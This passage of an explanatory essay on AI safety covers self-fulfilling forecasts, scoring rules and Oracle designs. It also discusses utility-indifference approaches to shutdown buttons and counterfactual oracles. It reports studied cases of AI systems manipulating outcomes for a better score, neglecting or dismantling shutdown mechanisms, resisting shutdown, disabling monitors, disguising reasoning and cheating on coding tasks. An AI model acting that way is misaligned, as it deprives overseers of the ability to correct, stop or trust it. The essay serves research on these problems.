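Stable and optimal models are also close to each other when influence is weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can change with the data. For the shares, this bound is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4, from 0.6 to 1.

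Much of the machine-learning literature treats the optimum as the goal. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can perform far worse than the optimum, and they develop algorithms that minimise performative risk directly. A lender who wants more accurate predictions has good reason to use these algorithms, but they would teach an Oracle to choose forecasts for their effects.

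### Training that rewards steering

Two training methods can use the same scores and produce different forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difference to whether the training method accounts for the forecast's influence on the outcome when it adjusts the model.

Suppose the Oracle forecasts 0.6 and the training program observes the outcome y. Ordinary gradient training, which adjusts a model in small steps down the slope of its loss, treats y as fixed. The slope of (p − y)² is 2(p − y), which averages 2(p − q). This average is zero at 0.6, so the forecast stays there on average. But the slope of the full expected loss, 0.3 − 0.1p, is −0.1 everywhere, so a method that follows it pushes the forecast to 1.

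A method can follow the full slope without a formula for how investors react, by trying different forecasts and keeping whichever scores best. If it tries 0.6 and 1 a few thousand times each, its average losses are about 0.24 and 0.20, so it settles on 1. Oesterheld and colleagues mention several methods of this kind, including policy gradients, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. Selection outside the training program can have the same effect. If engineers compare many training set-ups and keep the one whose model had the best total score after deployment, they favour models that steer, even if each model learned by ordinary gradient steps.

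Prediction markets, in which traders bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast, perform well in this analysis. If each trader is small, none gains much by moving the price, and the market settles close to a fixed point.

### Why proper scoring rules lose their guarantee

Proper scoring rules guarantee that an honest report gets the best expected score only if the report can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes this condition from a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. If the true probability depends on the report, the expected scores of two different reports are calculated from different probabilities, and the guarantee only covers comparisons under the same probability.

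Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper rule sometimes fails to reward honesty. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a way for the world to react to the report that has only that fixed point, yet a different report scores better.

The proof starts from a world where every forecast comes exactly true. All forecasts are then honest, but some score higher than the chosen forecast because they leave less uncertainty. The next step changes the world so that each outcome drifts slightly back towards the chosen forecast, which is now the only honest one. If the drift is small enough, one of those more extreme forecasts loses almost nothing from its slight inaccuracy and still scores higher than the chosen forecast.

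Such cases are common. The researchers showed that if the world's reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the very edge of the range. In the share example, raising the forecast from 0.60 to 0.61 makes the true probability 0.605. The penalty for misreporting is 0.000025, while the loss from uncertainty falls by about 0.001, some forty times as much. A small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the penalty, so it improves the score whenever it reduces uncertainty at all.

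They then put limits on the dishonesty. Let L be the largest change in the true probabilities per unit of change in the report. Under squared error, the best-scoring report p and the resulting true probabilities f(p) satisfy

distance(p, f(p)) ≤ L × distance(p, u)

where u gives every outcome the same probability. For a yes-or-no event, this means that the error is at most L times the report's distance from 50%. For the coin the limit is 0.2 × 0.167, or 0.033, which is exactly the error it makes. For the shares it is 0.25, and the error is 0.20. If L is below 1, dividing the right-hand side by 1 − L gives a limit on the distance from the fixed point.

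Logarithmic scoring, which developers use to train language models, works somewhat better. Under this rule, a forecast of 1 for something that doesn't happen receives an infinite penalty. The best report in the share example is therefore about 0.82, and the true probability is then about 0.71. The Oracle no longer reports false certainty, but its forecast is still 11 percentage points too high and still moves the share price.

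For yes-or-no events, designers who know the maximum influence can make the error as small as they like with a specially shaped scoring rule, but the stakes become very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half, and they proved that every rule with this guarantee has similarly uneven stakes. A model trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

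To see how large errors might be in less hand-picked cases, they generated random linear reactions for events with five possible outcomes and computed the best-scoring report for 948 of them. The average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.10, and errors above five or ten percentage points were common. The simulations are simplified, and nobody knows how strongly real readers would react to a trusted Oracle, but the results suggest that the problem isn't limited to extreme cases. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reached the same negative result in a model of yes-or-no forecasts, and found a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation once the model allows for audits.

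Even honest reporting would not always determine which forecast to give. The share example has exactly one honest forecast, but in other cases, reactions to the forecast can produce several or none.

### When no forecast is right, or several are

A forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, takes the standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck, who wrote in 1963 about an economist who predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise.

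Even when forecasting an event makes it less likely, an honest forecast may still be possible. If farmers respond gradually, with a few switching at a forecast of 30% and more at 60%, some forecast in between will be right. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous, but there may be none if the reaction jumps. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the event is certain if the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise. No forecast is right, and repeated retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. The forecast with the lowest loss is exactly one half, which assigns a 50% chance to something that then cannot happen.

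Other reactions produce more than one right answer. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while its readers decide whether to withdraw their savings. The probability of a run, given a published forecast p, is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these matches the bank's actual chance of failing if the newspaper prints it. The bank probably survives if the forecast is 10% and probably fails if it is 90%. Both forecasts are honest and both have an expected Brier loss of 0.09, so neither honesty nor the score is a reason to choose the one that saves the bank.

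An Oracle that could choose any forecast, honest or not, to minimise its Brier loss would report that a run is certain. That report would raise the probability of a run to 0.946 and give an expected loss of 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. The Oracle's objective doesn't include the bank's survival, but it would ruin the bank because a near-certain run is easier to predict than a calm week with some risk of a run.

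Repeated retraining can end in the panic even though it isn't aimed at it. If the first forecast is 59%, retraining gradually lowers it to 10%, but if the first forecast is 61%, retraining raises it to 90%. Two engineers who used the same data and method but started from these slightly different guesses would leave the bank in opposite conditions.

Picking a fixed point is therefore a choice over outcomes. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discuss a trusted oracle whose stock-market forecast comes true whether it predicts a rise or a fall. Ideally it would choose the forecast that is better for humanity, but then the designers have to specify what that means, which is the problem they had hoped to avoid by building an oracle. If the oracle instead chooses the fixed point with the least uncertainty, it is optimising the world for predictability. Among several honest forecasts,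 a strictly proper score always favours one at the edge of the range over one in the middle.

Oesterheld and colleagues think it is safer to let accidents such as the starting point determine the fixed point, because then nothing selects it to serve a goal. This removes the preference, but the bank's customers could still be harmed, and an engineer who understood the dynamics could pick the starting point to get the result they wanted. Any design for an Oracle whose answers people read, including LawZero's, needs some way to choose among fixed points.

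### Making predictors compete

Another approach is to ask about each possible reaction separately, as the terminal manager did earlier. A forecast affects an event through how people respond to it, so a forecast that already specifies their response has much less room to influence the event.

But the Predictor can now influence which action people choose. Hudson takes an example from Othman and Sandholm, who described the problem in 2010. In a version with the manager, cutting fees would keep the terminal open with probability 0.5, and an advertising campaign would do so with probability 0.25. The manager picks whichever action has the better forecast, and the Predictor receives a logarithmic score. If the Predictor answers honestly, the manager cuts fees and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that cutting fees would succeed with probability 0.2 but forecasts advertising honestly,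 the manager chooses advertising. The expected score then improves to −0.56, because an outcome with probability 0.25 is easier to predict than one with probability 0.5.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the manager always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest forecasts. A rule that rewarded the forecaster more for good outcomes could, but someone would have to specify which outcomes are good. Choosing at random among all the actions would also restore honesty, but few managers would agree to risk taking a terrible one.

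Hudson avoids the impossibility by making two or more predictors compete. Each receives its ordinary score minus the average score of the others. For two predictors with ordinary scores s₁ and s₂, the final scores are s₁ − s₂ and s₂ − s₁, which always add up to zero. If both answer honestly, each has an expected final score of zero whichever action the manager takes, so neither gains by steering the manager towards the more predictable action.

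The manager also needs a rule for disagreements, and in the simplest version believes the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose one predictor repeats the lie that cutting fees has a 20% chance, while the other honestly says 50%. The manager still cuts fees. The liar's expected score is −0.92 and the honest predictor's is −0.69, which leaves the liar with a net score of −0.22. If both tell the lie, the manager advertises and both get zero, but either could gain 0.22 by switching to the truth, and the other would lose the same amount. Overstating an action's chances fails too, because the manager acts on the overstated forecast and the honest predictor scores higher.

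Hudson proved that under this arrangement the manager always ends up with the best action and an honest forecast for it if the predictors are in equilibrium, meaning that none can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson also proved that any scoring rule that treats outcomes alike and achieves this must be zero-sum, so designers can't expect this kind of honesty to appear by accident.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for their effect on a simulated user's choices. With no countermeasure, a network became very accurate about whichever action the user took, but its accuracy across all the actions fell sharply and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept rising. In a second experiment, zero-sum training also removed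 manipulation that a network had already learned. It did so faster than training in a setting where forecasts had no influence, as long as the two competing forecasts differed slightly.

A predictor still has no direct reason to make accurate forecasts about actions the manager doesn't take, because those forecasts are never scored. Hudson shows that the manager can fix this for acceptable actions by sometimes choosing among them at random, without ever risking a disastrous one. Actions also have to be described in detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order, so a predictor can still influence the meal, for instance by forecasting disappointment so that the professor orders something cheap.

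The assumption that all predictors have the same information is more troubling. If one predictor has far more information about advertising than the other, its expected lead in score is larger when the manager advertises. This gives it an incentive to promote advertising and breaks the exact tie the method depends on. In the experiments, slight disagreement between forecasts did not bring back dishonesty, but both forecasts came from the same network. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities for each action are fixed, so it doesn't apply if the rival terminal reads the forecasts and responds to them.

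### Evidence from language models

There seem to be no experiments yet on whether language models choose self-fulfilling forecasts. Hudson's networks learned to manipulate because their training passed the gradient through the user's decision, which ordinary training on text doesn't do. This result shows that the incentive can produce manipulation, but not how often a language model would face that incentive or respond to it.

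The closest evidence comes from models forecasting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations to measure how often models did things such as give in to pushback or misuse a tool, and asked the models to predict those rates. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with actual behaviour. This rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. If a model had acted to make its own forecasts come true, the correlation should have been much stronger, although the experiment wasn't designed to test for this.

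When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned a model on a record of its own behaviour, the model learned to make some narrow predictions about itself, but the training also changed the behaviour it was predicting. No reader had to act on the predictions for this to happen, because the same network produced both the predictions and the behaviour.

Language models can also influence their own future training data. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applies the theory to "self-evolving" systems, in which deploying one version shapes the supervision that later versions receive. The paper treats a performatively stable model as a sensible target for such systems. A system that reached this target would resemble the retrained forecaster that settled at 0.6. It would have no incentive to steer, and a growing share of its evidence would come from its own effects.

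## Cancelling a preference with a compensating reward

If a system prefers one outcome to another, its designers could cancel the preference by giving it extra reward, equal to what it loses, when the less preferred outcome happens. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced this idea with a thought experiment in which nobody fully understands an AI's goals, so a guard stands ready to blow it up at the first sign of betrayal. A highly intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard before it betrayed anyone. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, disarming the explosives would only add a step that could go wrong. A treacherous AI would therefore probably leave them alone, and the guard could still stop it.

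Suppose the AI expects a utility of 10 if it carries on and 2 if the guard blows it up. The compensation is the difference, 8, which the designers add to its utility in every world where the explosion happens:

new utility if the event happens = old utility + (expected utility without the event − expected utility with it)

Without compensation, an AI that sees a 50% chance of an explosion has an expected utility of 6. Cutting the chance to 10% raises this to 9.2, so the AI would give up to 3.2 in utility to tamper with the detonator. With compensation, its expected utility is 10 whatever the chance of an explosion, so it gains nothing by tampering. The designers need to be able to read and edit the AI's utility function, but they don't have to understand what it values.

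Under Armstrong's conditions, the compensation must compare only worlds that share the same history up to the event, because the AI's prospects change over time. The event should also depend on something like a quantum measurement, such as one that determines whether the detonator's signal gets through. The AI then can't change the probability, and it never becomes certain of the result in advance. If it became certain, it would have to average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. An AI that rewrites itself might also keep the compensation but value betrayal more in situations that the compensation doesn't cover.

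### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied the method to a shutdown button. They call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. In their model, the agent takes one action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent then takes a second action. They required the agent to obey the button, not influence whether it is pressed, and otherwise pursue its normal goals, conditions that also appear in Thornley's later version of the shutdown problem. They also required the agent to build only successors that obey shutdown commands.

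A fixed compensating reward cancels a preference only if the amount is exactly right. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) simulated an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car gave the agent a reward of 2 until the public pressed a button to stop petrol car production, and −2 after that. Each electric car gave a reward of 1 both before and after the press. The agent built nine cars instead of ten and used the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the press to 2, the lobbying stopped. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one.

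The right amount also changes over time. If the AI in the explosives story wins a lottery and now expects 50 from carrying on, a fixed payment of 8 still brings the explosion only up to 10, so it has a reason to resist again. Soares and colleagues therefore recalculate the payment for each first action a. If N is the agent's normal utility and S its utility for shutting down properly, it receives N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a) if somebody does, where

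f(a) = E[N | not pressed; a] − E[S | pressed; a]

The vertical bar means "given that". The two S terms cancel on average, so the agent expects E[N | not pressed; a] whether or not somebody presses the button. It won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when somebody presses the button, because its first action has already fixed f(a) and only S can still vary.

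### Why the agent neglects its button

The same cancellation removes the agent's reasons to keep the shutdown mechanism in working order. Suppose a repair would lower the agent's utility by 0.01. Without the repair, pressing the shutdown button would leave heavy machinery running out of control, which has a value of −1,000 under S instead of 2.

| First action | Normal utility if not pressed | Shutdown utility if pressed | Compensation | Total if pressed |
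|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the mechanism | 9.99 | 2 | 7.99 | 9.99 |
| Skip the repair | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent skips the repair because 10 is more than 9.99 whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds however small the sacrifice and however large the harm. In their example, an agent writes software to control the machinery on a building site. It won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make those machines obey a shutdown command, so it has no reason to build successors that can be stopped. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopaedia entry on the method, attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which makes the compensating reward larger when the shutdown is worse. An agent that can edit its own code may therefore delete its shutdown function.

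Until the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press it. It would accept a bet that pays 0.01 if the button stays up and loses 1,000 if it goes down, even if a press were almost certain. This follows from requiring the agent to otherwise pursue its normal goals, if "otherwise" means "exactly as if there were no button". Soares and colleagues couldn't say how much the agent should instead give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Giving that behaviour absolute priority would also be a bad answer, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

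### Managing the news

The formula also gives the agent a strange reason to press its own button. Suppose its normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. It could also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[N | not pressed; build the arm] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't change the odds of heads.

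The philosopher David Lewis criticised one theory of choice for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", which means choosing an action because it would be evidence of a good outcome, even though it does nothing to cause that outcome. The agent with the arm does this. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button for it. If people tended to press the button after what the agent considered good news, it would have a reason to change those people.

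The mistake is conditioning on the button instead of intervening on it. With the arm in place, an unpressed button is evidence of heads. If an engineer holds the arm back, which is do(not pressed), the button is no longer evidence about the coin, and the plan is worth 5 again.

The compensating reward must also fit the particular toss. If the agent received the average of 5 after every press, then with the arm it would get 10 after heads and 5 after tails, for an average of 7.5, so it would still build the arm. The reward should instead equal the counterfactual amount the agent would have received after the same toss if the button had stayed up. That amount is 0 after tails, so with the arm the agent would get 10 after heads and 0 after tails, and would gain nothing by building it. Armstrong's rule of comparing only worlds with the same history has this effect for anything that happens before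 the press. Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news, but found the agent's neglect of the button harder to fix.

Telling the agent to treat the chance of a press as fixed doesn't help if it still conditions on the button. In an example from Arbital, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, and the agent calculates as though the button always had a 25% chance of being down. It commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, then plans as though this cut the chance of impact to 25%. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor suggested intervening on the button instead, in each part of the calculation. According to Arbital, such an agent might still assign almost no probability to the world it is actually in, because it ignores real correlations between the button and everything else.

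### Events the agent cannot rig

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) distinguish three goals that designers might have. With event-dependent rewards, an agent's reward depends on an event, but the agent has no motive to change the event's probability. With effective disbelief, the agent behaves as if some event could never happen. With a seamless transition, the agent switches from one reward to another but acts beforehand as if it didn't expect the switch.

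The first goal is difficult because an agent may try to influence which reward it will have. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows its programmers will say "cake" if it asks. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1 point. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and can cause three deaths, each worth half a point, for a total of 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

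An event is riggable if its probability depends on the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Event X is unriggable if, after any history h and for any two policies π and π′,

P(X | h, π) = P(X | h, π′)

An Oracle whose forecasts investors read can influence whether a share price is above 100 euros, so that event is riggable. Tomorrow's rain is unriggable for a weather model because its forecast can't affect the weather. Armstrong and O'Rourke replace a riggable event in the reward with an unriggable one that resembles it.

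### The wristband robot

In the paper's example, a robot works at a concert venue where half the customers are adults and only adults may drink. At the door, the robot can give a customer a wristband, refuse one or ask for ID. Two in three customers look their true age group. Staff check 1% of customers at random, and if the robot has made a mistake, they correct the wristband and the robot loses 1 point. It also loses 1 point for asking for ID. Later, at the bar, the robot gains 1 point for serving a customer with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a customer without one.

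If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look adult, it makes a mistake a third of the time and loses an average of 1/300 of a point in fines. Half the customers wear wristbands and buy drinks, so it averages about 0.497 points per customer. If it gives everyone a wristband, its average fine rises to 1/200, but 199 in 200 customers keep their wristbands, so it averages 0.99 points. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband and serves 99% of the minors.

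The *policy counterfactual* replaces "has a wristband" with "would have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID". The new condition is true of adults and false of minors, and the robot can't change anyone's age. The robot gains a point for serving an adult and loses one for serving a minor, so it serves people it believes to be adults. Giving a wristband to someone who looks young gains it nothing at the bar and doubles the expected fine at the door. The default policy, here always asking for ID, doesn't have to be a good one, because the robot only considers what would happen under it.

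One drawback is that the real wristband no longer controls the robot. If the manager cut the wristband off a drunk adult, the robot would still earn a point for serving that customer. Designers who want people to be able to steer the system through the event need a different method.

The *causal counterfactual* uses two rare events: "staff checked this customer, who is an adult" and "staff checked this customer, who is a minor". The robot gains a point for serving a drink in the first case, loses one in the second, and gets nothing for serving the other 99%. It can't influence either event, because staff choose customers at random. Unless it has been fined, it doesn't know whom they checked, so it must treat every customer as possibly checked. A customer who still has a wristband might be a checked adult but can't be a checked minor, because staff would have removed a checked minor's wristband.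 The robot therefore serves people with wristbands and refuses people without them, so its choice depends on the real wristband again.

The robot still gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands. There is a 1 in 300 chance that a customer who looks young is an adult and that staff check them, and in that case the customer ends up with a wristband whatever the robot did at the door. The robot's expected income from drinks is the same either way, so only the fine matters.

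| What the drink reward depends on | Average if only people who look adult get wristbands | Average if everyone gets one |
|---|---|---|
| The actual wristband | 0.497 | 0.990 |
| The policy counterfactual | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| The causal counterfactual | 0.0017 | 0 |

The last two margins are enough for a maximiser, but a robot that learned by trial and error might need very many customers to detect a difference of 0.0017.

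The forum post *All the indifference designs* points out that the rare event used in the causal counterfactual may also be a poor stand-in for the ordinary one. In the explosives story, the AI's compensation is based on worlds where the guard presses the detonator and the signal fails, but the designers meant to compare the explosion with worlds where the guard decides not to press. The AI therefore plans for a guard who has just seen the detonator fail, who will behave very differently from one who saw no reason to use it.

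### Acting as if an event were impossible

Effective disbelief requires only a constant. Suppose the agent receives a fixed reward c whenever an event Z happens, and its ordinary reward R otherwise. Its expected reward from a policy π is

P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × E[R | not Z, π]

If Z is unriggable, the agent can't change P(Z), and c is the same whatever it does. It can therefore improve its total only by raising E[R | not Z, π], which is what an agent that believed Z was impossible would try to maximise. The agent can still have accurate beliefs about how likely Z is, but it gains nothing by preparing for it. If it could influence Z, it would compare c with the reward it expected without Z, then seek or avoid Z accordingly.

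For the robot, let Z be "staff don't check this customer", with a reward of 0 when Z happens. The robot then behaves as though staff checked everyone. Going by appearances would earn an average of 1/2 for drinks and cost 1/3 in fines, leaving 1/6. Giving everyone a wristband would earn 1/2 and cost 1/2, leaving 0. So the robot goes by appearances, even though staff still check only one customer in a hundred. A counterfactual oracle applies this result by letting Z be the event that somebody reads the answer.

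A seamless transition comes closest to Armstrong's original idea. When the reward switches from R to R′, the agent receives a one-off correction:

C = (what it could have expected under R) − (what it now expects under R′)

With expectations of 10 and 2, the correction is again 8. For the robot, the switch happens between the door and the bar. A customer with a wristband is expected to earn the robot 1 point at the bar, so the correction subtracts 1 point, and the robot gains nothing from extra wristbands. The robot works only for its door reward before the switch and only for its bar reward afterwards.

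Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore aim for behaviour that Soares and colleagues had counted as a failure, because an agent that acts as if it didn't expect a switch won't prepare for one. That may be acceptable for a robot moving from the door to the bar, but less so for an agent that should maintain its shutdown mechanism. The correction is also unstable, because the agent would expect to neither gain nor lose anything by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of R′, so that the agent has a small reason to keep the correction.

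### Carey's objection

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested several safeguards on a system that might contain a programming error. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), an AI is unsure what a human values and treats the human's instructions as evidence. In Carey's example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a safe one is worth 1. One AI in ten has a sign error and values the risky action at 2 or 54. It takes that action whatever the human says, because no evidence about the human's values could make the action look worse than the safe one. There is a 5% chance that the AI has the error and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the human's expected value by 2.5, more than the human could ever gain.

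An AI wired to obey a shutdown command will shut down when told to, unless it can avoid the place where the button works. Carey then added a compensating reward, so that once the AI reaches the button, it expects the same reward whether or not it shuts down. If going around the button would earn slightly less reward, the AI takes the normal route and people can stop it. But it might also find a use for the button's parts. If it expects a reward of 10 with the button in place and 10.01 after dismantling it, it will dismantle the button, so safety depends on whether the parts are useful to the AI.

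Designers could instead make shutdown worth as much to the AI as avoiding it, but then the AI's options tie and its choice is often undefined. Carey considered having the AI defer to people whenever there is a tie. But with this compensation, shutting down always ties with the best alternative, so the AI would defer whenever it could shut down, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

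Thorstad, who favours learning from requests, reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that bears on how current models treat such commands. Schlatter's team gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. Three models avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. This suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, but it doesn't address Carey's case, in which a faulty AI understands the command.

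Other replies change the method. Holtman built a safety layer that calculates the compensating reward when somebody presses the button, and proved that it meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in a large class of simulated worlds. The agent also has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. The proofs don't cover "hostile" worlds with forces strong enough to break the layer, and Holtman later found a case where an agent met every requirement and was still less corrigible than people would want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives up indifference to the button and ranks a working button above the agent's task, so no gain on the task can make up for losing the button. That agent would give up the 0.01 for repairs, but only because it is no longer indifferent to whether the button works.

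*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) deliberately breaks the tie between accepting and refusing. The agent first gets the ability to refuse any shutdown or change of goal without losing reward, so it has no reason to put effort into blocking the request. Its new reward for an action is the reward it predicts the action would have earned if it had refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Suppose going straight to a target is worth 10 with refusal, and a detour to disable the shutdown signal first is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.01, going straight and accepting shutdown scores 10.01, the highest of the four combinations. The agent receives this reward when it selects the action, so later events can't change its size.

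Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by changing only the prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time. As Hudson intended, the change removed their reason to avoid being shut down without changing the rest of their goal.

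This change does not resolve Carey's scrap-value case. If taking the button apart is worth 10.01 with refusal, it still scores higher than leaving the button in place. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block shutdown as a side effect of something else, and that disrupting the update channel must leave the agent at least slightly worse off.

### What designers would have to list

A compensating reward covers one specified event. An Oracle that forecasts the shipping share would need separate rewards for clients leaving, for the bank adding computing power, for engineers retraining it on new market data, and for anything else that its answer affects and that affects its future scores. If its designers don't know what it values, as in Armstrong's story, the rewards would also have to cover the rival company, the terminal and the town.

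These events affect one another, so the payments would have to cover their combinations. Thirty yes-or-no events have more than a billion combinations. For each one, someone or something would have to estimate what the Oracle would have expected otherwise, given everything that had happened so far. Armstrong expected an AI to be much better than people at sorting possible worlds in this way, but thought it dangerous to leave this to the AI.

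The price itself can't go on the list. Suppose the Oracle loses the squared error of its forecast o, and designers compensate it so that it has no preference between a final price of 80 and one of 120. If the price ends at 80, it receives

−(80 − o)² + [−(120 − o)² + (80 − o)²] = −(120 − o)²

This is the same score it would get at 120. The Oracle therefore forecasts 120 even if the accounts make 80 almost certain, just as the agent with the button plans as if nobody will press it. Designers would have to remove the Oracle's incentive to move the price while keeping its incentive to predict it, but a compensating reward tied to the price removes both.

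Even when the only goal is to keep a shutdown signal open, Hudson doubts that designers could list every way of blocking it, because there may be too many, or the AI may notice one they missed. Hudson's extension to agents that build other agents also assumes a known list of the actions that create uncorrectable agents. The effects of an Oracle's answer are far more varied, but they all depend on somebody reading it, and designers can control whether anyone does.

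## Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An Oracle that earns nothing for any answer people read has nothing to gain from influencing its readers. The simplest such Oracle is switched off before anyone reads its answer and is never rewarded. It is safe but useless because, like an Oracle that values every outcome equally, it has no reason to get anything right. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" does have a reason to answer correctly, because it earns a score on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer, and only then. The idea grew out of Armstrong's work on compensating rewards. In the forum post *The germ of an idea*, Armstrong suggested that the method for making an AI indifferent to explosives could also make an Oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its message.

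### One round, step by step

Suppose a bank wants to know F, the price of the shipping share in three months. A single round, or episode, goes as follows:

1. The Oracle gives its answer, o, which goes into a sealed store.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. Call the erasure E, and suppose it has a probability of 1%.
3. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the Oracle down at once with a reward of 0. Only then does the bank read the answer.
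4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic scorer waits three months, looks up the price in a source that the designers chose beforehand, and pays the Oracle S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The Oracle's expected reward for answering o is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E, o] + P(not E) × 0

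The random device fixes P(E), so no answer can change it, and only the expected score after an erasure matters. After an erasure, investors haven't seen o, so they behave in the same way whatever it was. The price then has the same distribution for every possible answer, and in particular

E[F | E, o] = E[F | E]

This restores the condition that proper scoring rules need. Under squared error, the expected score after an erasure splits, as the Brier loss did, into uncertainty and misreporting:

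E[−(F − o)² | E] = −(variance of F given E) − (E[F | E] − o)²

The Oracle can no longer reduce the variance through its answer, so its best option is to make the last term zero by answering o = E[F | E], the expected price if nobody reads the forecast.

The chance of erasure can be very small without changing this answer. Suppose prices of 110 and 130 are equally likely when nobody reads the forecast. With a 1% chance of erasure, an answer of 120 has an expected reward of −1 and an answer of 130 has one of −2. With a 0.1% chance, the expected rewards are −0.1 and −0.2, so 120 is still better. The Oracle can correctly assign a 99% probability to people reading its answer and still answer as if nobody will, which makes it a case of effective disbelief.

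The Oracle no longer gains any reward from an answer that would persuade its keepers to release it. If they read the answer, the episode has already ended with a reward of 0, and if the answer is erased, they never read it. The Oracle may still prefer one of these cases to the other. A reward based on squared error is never above zero, so an Oracle scored this way would do better if people read all its answers. The design therefore relies on the Oracle being unable to influence the random device.

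### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units, and its only input was the identity of the company. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i, so profits ran from 25 down to 0. If the forecast was public, investors and consumers reacted to it, and the profit was

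0.7 × (profit without a forecast) + 0.6 × (forecast)

The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. It still made errors on public forecasts because it was predicting what would have happened if nobody had seen them.

The company makes a profit of 6 without a forecast, and the trained network answers 6. Once that answer is public, the profit is 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. The fixed point is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. If engineers had repeatedly retrained the network on the results of its public forecasts, its answer would have approached 10.5, with each retraining removing 40% of the remaining gap.

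In this artificial economy, every public forecast is too low by 30% of the company's original profit. A perfectly trained network that answered equally often about each company would therefore still have a mean squared error of about 19 on its public forecasts. The experiment illustrates the gap well, but it doesn't test safety, because a network this simple couldn't have planned to manipulate investors under any reward.

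### When the gap matters

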